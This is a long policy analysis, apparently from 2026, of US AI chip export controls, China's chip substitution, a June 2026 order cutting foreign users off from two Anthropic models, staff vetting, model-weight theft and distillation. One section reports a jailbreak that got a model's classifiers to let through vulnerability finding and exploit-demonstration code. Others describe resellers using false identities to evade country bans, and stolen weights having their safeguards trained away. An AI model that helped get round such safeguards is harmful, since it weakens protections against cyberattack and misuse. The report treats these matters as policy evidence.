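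How much of the loss domestic chips replace depends on what China would have bought without the controls. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls began. If China would have bought 20 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it would have received 4.6 million. Huawei's output is about a fifth of that. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to have more than half of the domestic market, so if the other Chinese makers together supply as much compute as Huawei, domestic chips replace almost two-fifths of the loss. Both fractions are rough upper limits, because China would have made some of these chips anyway.

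### Why market share misleads

The Chinese share of China's AI chip market ranges from 41 to almost 90 percent, depending on what is counted. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* reports a Bloomberg survey of executives, and TrendForce's own projections for 2026 differ widely.

| Who estimated it | What it measures | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Cards shipped in China in 2025 | 41% |
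| Executives surveyed by Bloomberg | Their AI chip budgets for the next 12 months | 46% |
| TrendForce, cited by CSIS | China's AI chip market in 2026 | 50% |
| TrendForce in August 2026 | China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The last figure comes from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) and covers only high-end chips. In the same article, TrendForce wrote that it was highly uncertain whether H200 shipments into China would succeed. If hardly any foreign chips get in, domestic chips will make up most of the market even if there are few of them.

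In a hypothetical market, Chinese companies buy 60 foreign chips and 40 domestic ones. The next year, imports fall to 5 and domestic production rises to 45. The domestic share rises from 40 to 90 percent, but the companies have half as many new chips as before.

Something similar happened with the H200. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so these chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. If Huawei's chips and these H200s were the whole market, admitting the H200s would increase China's supply of compute by two-thirds and cut the domestic share from 100 to about 60 percent.

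Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay that if Ascend chips did the same job. TrendForce itself says in *2026 China AI Chip Industry* that the gap between China's demand for compute and its supply is widening.

### What the controls changed

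China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. In 2014 and 2015 the government began a programme that has since received an estimated $150 billion of public money, about three times what the United States authorised in its 2022 CHIPS Act. The government wanted Chinese factories to supply 70 percent of the country's chips of all kinds by the end of 2025, but CSIS says they supplied only about 30 percent. It had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese products, but most preferred foreign ones because they were better.

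CSIS argues that the controls gave Chinese manufacturers a reason of their own to switch to domestic suppliers, because a manufacturer that might lose its American supplier will accept a worse Chinese one. The best evidence is the Chinese market for chipmaking tools, where domestic toolmakers held 10 to 15 percent before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, exceeding the official target of 30 percent. Most of the gains are probably in tools for older chips.

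The timing is consistent with US controls causing the switch to Chinese-made chips, but the Chinese government was also increasing pressure to switch. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. If Beijing gave such orders because of the US controls, the controls still caused the substitution indirectly. But some of the orders might have come anyway, and there is no similar country without controls to compare with China.

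Sales of tools for bonding layers of circuits, most of which are outside the export controls, offer slight evidence that the controls drive much of the switch to Chinese tools where they apply. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to get around SMIC's limits. Besi, a leading maker of bonding tools, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. So Chinese companies bought more foreign tools where they could still buy them freely. However, these figures cover one company over one year, and Chinese toolmakers have started to make bonding machines too.

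Some of the evidence that the controls had an effect is weak. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls began, but they began only in October. If output was otherwise steady, the controls would have had to cut it by about 40 percent in the last quarter to cause the whole fall, so something else must explain most of it.

It's also unclear whether scarcity has led to real inventions, as some versions of the theory of induced innovation predict. Huawei reports that stacking layers raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent and cut power use by 41 percent. But it doesn't plan to use the method in an AI chip until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser layers in 2028. The controls may have made Huawei rely more on stacking, but they didn't lead it to a method Nvidia had missed.

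### The H200 episode

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China tested how Chinese buyers would respond when a good American chip became available again. On 13 January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the new licensing policy. Exporters had to show, among other things, that their sales wouldn't reduce supply to American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half of what US customers received. The chips also had to go through the United States for testing, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

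A Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia hadn't sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy 75,000 chips each, but none had shipped, as The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported. In July, another official told Congress that China and Hong Kong had received "very few" of the chips, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

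The delay now came mostly from the Chinese side. In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import about 10,000 H200s each and required its state planning agency to approve every further purchase. Citing a Financial Times report, Goel writes in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep most of their American chips outside the mainland. The Financial Times report put the US limit at 100,000 chips per company instead of 75,000.

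| Stage | Number of H200s | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under US licences | 750,000 (10 companies × 75,000) | May 2026 |
| Likely total of Chinese approvals | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Delivered on the mainland | About 10,000 each to several companies | By November 2026 |

A US licence allows a company to order chips but doesn't require it to, and Chinese customs can still block chips that have been ordered. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That generation includes the H200, but Nvidia didn't say how much of the revenue came from it. If all of it did, at an assumed $30,000 a chip, Nvidia sold 80,000 H200s, about a tenth of the licensed maximum.

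*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had issued its new rule on rented chips the day before the announcement, but Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s in large numbers would have been enough reason to stop shipping them.

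### Do sales keep China dependent?

Huang's main argument for selling to China was that a ban gives Chinese rivals a protected market. He said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will lose the income and practice it needs to catch up.

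Chinese chipmakers have gained from the lack of competition. Cambricon, one of Huawei's domestic rivals, doubled its revenue to about 6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves*. Its profit more than doubled. But its research spending grew by only 30 percent and was about 12 percent of revenue, so not all of the money from a protected market goes into better chips.

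McGuire argues for keeping the controls. He estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Beijing would also keep supporting its own industry, so the United States would supply the compute without stopping Huawei. China spent heavily on replacing foreign chips before 2022, when it could still buy them, which supports this argument.

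The argument depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or short of parts. Suppose Huawei can make 100 chips and Chinese companies want 250. If Nvidia sells them 60, Huawei still sells all 100, and China has 60 more chips. The sale slows Huawei down only if it takes customers Huawei could have served. At present Huawei is short of parts. Its chairman at the time, Eric Xu, said it had no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

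Nvidia's argument is stronger in the long term. Imports could leave Huawei with less profit to invest. They could also discourage memory makers from building HBM factories, as could any doubt about how long a ban will last. Developers who stay with CUDA also won't help improve CANN. But Beijing can prevent much of this by limiting imports, as it has done.

The H200 episode fits the reply to Huang better than it fits Huang's argument. Beijing let in small numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to run models on domestic chips, so China was buying Nvidia chips and replacing them at the same time. The deliveries were far too small to give China the boost that McGuire feared. McGuire had also called China's earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". That looks less likely now, because Beijing kept limiting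 imports after Washington offered a chip about six times as powerful.

Both arguments tend to overlook that Chinese companies and the Chinese government want different things. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Companies still want American chips, but US sales can't guarantee that they will depend on those chips if Beijing can block imports.

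### What American suppliers lose

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for Nvidia's newest chips. Both could be right while Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. Once it can make more than its other customers want, it will lose sales by being shut out of the Chinese market, which may then be harder to win back.

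The H200s in Hong Kong are different because Nvidia has already made them. At $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, and they lose value as newer chips come out. Nvidia can look for other buyers, but those buyers can also choose its newer chips, which Chinese companies can't.

American toolmakers may have more to fear in the long run. CSIS reports that many of them are still selling more to China every year because the Chinese chip industry is growing so fast. They told CSIS that sales would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers hadn't been replacing American equipment. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the growing share of Chinese toolmakers supports their claim. The foreign share of the market fell from 75 to 65 percent between 2024 and 2025. With a fall that large, 20 percent growth in the whole market would raise foreign sales by only 4 percent at constant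 prices. A chipmaker that has adapted its production line to Chinese tools has little reason to change back, so American toolmakers could go on losing sales even after Washington lifts the controls.

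## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every foreign person in the world unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Before this order, the US had used export controls to restrict AI chips, but never to cut off foreign users of a leading model.

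### From release to restoration

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, refuses many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refuses fewer, and was available only to a small number of approved organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in their own software. An article on Mondaq confuses Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, a different model that Anthropic gave to a similar group in April.

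The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence to send either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

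On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter didn't mention an exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to give more of the company's partners, including those abroad, access to Mythos 5.

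### The reported way round the safeguards

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. He gave Anthropic no details. The company gathered from officials that they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5.

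Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. The Amazon researchers got Fable to point out several weaknesses in a piece of software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work that the classifiers would normally block only because of the safety margin.

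Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If those tests are sound, a Chinese intelligence service could have used Kimi to obtain everything in the Amazon report despite the order.

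Anthropic had an interest in that result, and it chose the tests. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, called both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), when a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the same centre. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than what was in the Amazon report. Some people suspected another motive, because the administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance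 and fully autonomous weapons.

Even if the jailbreak was dangerous, a nationality ban was an odd remedy. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Russian spy, and a spy can borrow an American's account. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

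### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. BIS has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but none had covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

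The letter relied on two powers. The first is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is hard to see how it covers a programmer in Canada. The second, which the department had apparently never used before, is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

It's also doubtful whether chatting with a model is an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside the rules, and Congress hadn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change that.

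The government could answer that a user can extract some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer isn't a deemed export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The objection to the order is weaker for Anthropic's employees than for ordinary users, because some employees handle the weights themselves, and giving a foreign employee the weights probably is a release.

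No court settled the question before the order ended. Legion, a legal technology company whose programmers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress had already asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 law. Kessler later testified that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

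### What the settlement left open

Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also offered officials earlier access to new models, computing power for joint research, and staff to help with testing.

In return, Anthropic could bring its models back online, but it had no assurance that it could keep them there. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. The terms bound only Anthropic, so other companies couldn't tell from them what would trigger a similar order.

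AI companies did learn that such an order was possible. Ten days before it, President Trump had set up a scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release, which he said was voluntary. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the scheme. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers at the government's request.

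### Why citizenship is hard to check online

An AI company can estimate a user's location from an internet address and see the country where a credit card was issued, but neither reveals citizenship. Even a foreign passport doesn't show that the order bars a user, because its holder may be a permanent resident. To comply, Anthropic would have needed immigration papers from many of its foreign-born users and proof of citizenship from Americans.

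Even small error rates affect many people at this scale. If 100 million foreigners and 50 million Americans used a service whose checks were right 99 percent of the time, a million foreigners would still get in, each a possible violation, and half a million Americans would be locked out. Many business customers also build a model into their own products, so the AI company receives requests from the customer's server and may know nothing about the person typing.

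With months to prepare, Anthropic could probably have checked most users' nationality well enough. Its privacy policy now allows it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, Mondaq reports. If it builds such checks, a second order could exclude foreign nationals without shutting out everyone else. That would reduce the harm to the United States and might make the government more willing to issue one.

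### Foreign staff at American laboratories

For employees the problem is the reverse. A laboratory knows its employees' legal status, but it depends heavily on those whom the order excluded.

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Georgetown research centre cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that among researchers at American institutions who had papers at a leading conference in 2019, only 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, while 27 percent had taken it in China. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 new researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Labs in 2025 were immigrants, and that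 seven had been born in China.

None of these figures measures the share of staff the order affected. A researcher born in Beijing who has since become a permanent resident could keep working, and many of the 70 percent have probably been in the country long enough to gain that status. The laboratories don't publish how many of them still lack it.

Even a moderate share of foreign staff would disrupt most teams. If 30 percent of a laboratory's staff were foreign persons, spread at random, only about one in six five-person teams would have no foreign members (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The other teams would have to divide their work between people who are allowed to use the model and people who are not. Anthropic's foreign staff could still use its older models. The company did not quantify the work it lost in either of its two statements about the order.

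The greater harm may be that some researchers decide not to come to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, despite visa delays and accusations of spying. But a growing share of China's best researchers seemed to be staying in China. The pattern resembles that under the immigration quotas of the 1920s, although Chinese laboratories have also become much better places to work.

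The few who leave can matter too. Ten of the 100 went to Chinese institutions, including Yang Zhilin, who studied at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot made one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests. Yang's case suggests how much one researcher can take elsewhere, but it doesn't show what a ban would do, because nobody excluded him.

### Customers and allies

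The order came three days after the release, when few customers could have come to depend on the new models, and Anthropic's older ones stayed online. Even so, the law firm Spencer Fane advised companies to specify in their contracts who pays if a government shuts off a model, and to have a second supplier ready.

Allied governments were angrier, partly because the ban did not distinguish them from China. It shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The G7 leaders met in France that week, and the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset", a Brussels policy researcher told Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron used the meeting to seek ways for trusted partners in Europe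 to keep access.

European politicians from the centre to the far right called for AI controlled by their own countries (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). A University of Surrey paper was more modest, recommending that Britain negotiate guaranteed access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, and invest only in the AI that a mid-sized country can afford.

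In September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it allowed similar American organisations to do so, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. The timing suggests the order made Anthropic more cautious about foreign access, but the company may have had other reasons.

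The 18-day order showed that a company will comply within hours, that an order against foreigners can also shut out Americans, and that allies will complain. It was far too short for anyone to build a rival model, move a laboratory or finish a degree in another country. The immigration quotas of the 1920s had no statistically clear effect on patents for about six years. Any lasting effect of the June order will depend less on those 18 days than on whether researchers and foreign customers expect another order. Such an effect might appear in later years in the nationalities of new recruits or in the share of European contracts that go to non-American models, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of the chip rules, visa fees and tariffs of the same period.

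### Americans in Chinese chip plants

An earlier citizenship rule, part of the October 2022 chip controls, has had longer to take effect. It restricted Americans abroad rather than foreigners using American technology. It required US citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees to get a licence before helping to develop or produce chips at China's most advanced plants, even if everything they worked with was foreign.

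Within days, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Dozens of senior people at Chinese chip companies held US passports and had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship, unless they could get a licence or move to work the rule didn't cover. A year later BIS exempted Americans employed by companies based in the United States and many allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese companies.

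YMTC kept making advanced memory, and in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a more advanced process than the rule was meant to allow. The loss of American engineers may still have slowed YMTC and SMIC, but the United States restricted their access to equipment at the same time, so we can't separate the effects of the two restrictions.

ASML could send Dutch engineers instead of American ones, and Chinese companies could promote or recruit people with other passports. The rule was easy to apply and easy for companies to cope with because it covered a small group whose employers knew who they were. The June order covered almost everyone outside the United States, so its targets couldn't replace the excluded people with permitted ones, but they could switch to another company's model.

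### Vetting individual employees

The case for excluding foreign staff is strongest where they can copy model weights, because a theft can't be undone. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home, and a background check may not uncover the threat. Employers can also verify nationality more easily than loyalty.

However, nationality is a poor guide to who will steal. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 foreign employees and two of them are spies. Barring all 1,000 would stop both spies, but it would also exclude 998 honest researchers, and it wouldn't stop an American bribed by a foreign service. Nor would it prevent theft by outsiders. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of its technology, according to Low (2025).

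If the laboratory instead screens the 1,000 with a method that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people, it will probably catch one or both spies and accuse about 50 innocent researchers. That is much better than excluding all 998 innocent people, but still bad. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026).

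*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes to reduce both kinds of error by vetting employees according to their access. Most would need only a check of their legal status and a search of official blacklists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face questions about travel, business ties and regular contacts abroad. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would undergo something closer to a government security clearance. If 40 people in the example can copy the weights, the strictest screening wrongly flags two people instead of 50, and a spy among the other 960 can't reach the weights. The laboratory would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the responses, because the models can produce controlled information that nobody had stored in a file.

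Defence contractors and chipmakers have worked this way for decades, though their record doesn't show how many spies they missed. The Federation of American Scientists also argues that a researcher whom the government turns away still has the ideas it was worried about, and now has a reason to take them to someone else.

Vetting has its own legal obstacles. Most of the leading laboratories are in California, where an employer that pays an outside firm for certain background reports must tell the candidate what the firm is investigating and let the candidate request a copy. Few companies want to show a suspected agent the evidence against him. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic order offered AI companies the government's help with vetting. That help could let officials keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation.

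Some Chinese researchers would face restrictions even after they passed vetting. An employer can apply for a licence for one person at a time and must keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to access military technical data. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* therefore suggests keeping them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but letting them use the model for other work.

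## Copying restricted models and replacing them with open ones

A laboratory can lose the advantage of secret weights even if it vets its employees well and nobody steals them. A competitor can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities from its answers, and the main American accusations against Chinese laboratories in 2026 were about this practice. Users who can't get the restricted model may find a free open-weight one good enough.

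### The US rule on weights

The US government justified its January 2025 control on closed model weights mainly by the risk of misuse. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites assessments by US agencies that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. The rule required a licence to export the weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial for most countries. But companies from the 18 exempt allies could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met US security guidelines. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, when BIS issued the rule, it didn't think any existing model was large enough to be covered.

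BIS extended the control to models that companies trained abroad on American chips, including fine-tuned copies. BIS (2025) also warned cloud companies that a customer's finished weights might well cross borders "due to their digital nature", and told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

The control would have exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, but it compared them only by how much computing their training took. Each larger open model that someone published would therefore have loosened the control. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 calculations, American companies could have exported any closed model trained with fewer, even one that was better because of its methods or data.

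According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept two parts of the January 2025 package, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips. It kept nothing on model weights, so the United States has no standing rule aimed at them, though the June 2026 order showed that the Commerce Department can restrict one company's models by letter. Because BIS never enforced the 2025 control on weights, we can't tell how well it would have worked. A licence requirement only restrains companies that apply for a licence, so the security guidelines would have been the useful part against theft.

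### Stolen weights and smuggled chips

A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second can copy a terabyte of model weights in a little over two hours. The thief then has the whole model, including abilities the developer had blocked, because anyone who holds the weights can train the safeguards away. The developer can't undo the loss. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, points out that even if a site such as Hugging Face removes published weights, people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

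Partial success is therefore worth much less to a laboratory guarding weights than to a customs service looking for chips. Suppose smugglers ship many chips, thieves make ten separate attempts on a laboratory's weights, and the authorities stop the same share of both:

| Share of attempts stopped | Chips that get through | Chance that at least one theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
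| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

Intercepting nine in ten smuggled chips deprives the buyers of 90 percent of the smuggled computing power, but preventing the same share of model thefts probably still leaves someone with a complete copy. Everyone gains access to the model only if the thief publishes that copy, and a government that had stolen a leading model might prefer to keep it secret.

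Running a stolen model still takes chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, and in practice probably two servers with eight each. If 16 chips can serve 500 people at once (an illustrative figure), a hacking unit in an intelligence service could manage with one or two such sets, while a company with five million people using its service at once would need 160,000 chips. Chip controls can keep a thief from building a large business on a stolen model, but they hardly limit a small team using it for espionage.

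Stolen weights also go out of date, because the original laboratory will usually have a better model within months. The thief can train them further, but needs compute to do so.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, the model that gives the answers is called the "teacher" and the one that learns from them the "student". Models write text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. The student estimates how likely each token of the teacher's answer is, and training reduces

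loss = −Σ ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the student first gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22.

A company that distills its own model can train the new model on the probabilities that the original model gave to each possible next word, such as 60 percent for one word, 30 percent for a second and 10 percent for a third. An outsider usually sees only the word that the original model produced, and needs many more answers to get the same information.

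The student model learns skills that show in the teacher's answers, so it may learn little about law if the questions are all about programming. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and its own size and earlier training limit how much it can absorb. Students generally learn more from worked solutions than from final answers, which is probably why Chinese laboratories have tried to obtain the reasoning Claude produces before it replies. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that small models learned mathematics better from the worked solutions of its R1 model than from their own trial and error. But DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, so we can't infer from this result how much a laboratory gains from an American model that hides part of its reasoning.

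Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. A developer who wants to can still train the distilled model to refuse dangerous requests. Models trained without distillation also depend on the developer's willingness to add safeguards, so this is an objection to careless developers more than to distillation itself.

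Developers who distill a model have to wait for the original, just as the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers did. But the developers' wait is much shorter, because they can start the day the original model goes on sale.

### Bans by country and owner

Most leading AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and some refuse customers from particular countries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it doesn't sell, which is its version of the headquarters test for chips. It enforces the ban by closing accounts.

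Many people get around these bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who open accounts under false identities and sell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A bird-flu researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology stopped the researcher from using its stronger models for this work, so the researcher used two weak ones and, by Anthropic's estimate, got mostly clerical help. In this case the filters, which apply to all users, seem to have achieved more than the country restriction.

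### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China in writing that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

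In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. The largest involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic attributed it to operators linked to Alibaba, according to a news report on the website of the American radio station WDEZ. The campaign averaged about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the February case.

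Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept its replies as training data. If so, some of those customers were using Claude without knowing it, and some of their conversations contained sensitive information.

Cost would not have been much of an obstacle for a company of Alibaba's size. If the 151 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each and the price was $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $2.3 million. Answers ten times as long would have cost about $23 million.

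The US government made the broadest claim. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the extracted data.

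### How strong the evidence is

The agencies' account has at least one error. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but then the agencies' dates are wrong.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Fable was online for only three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 in July. If Moonshot had access only while Fable was publicly available, it had less than five weeks to collect data. That is enough to influence the last stages of K3's training but not to provide its foundation. Anthropic does say that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos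 class, and that it saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

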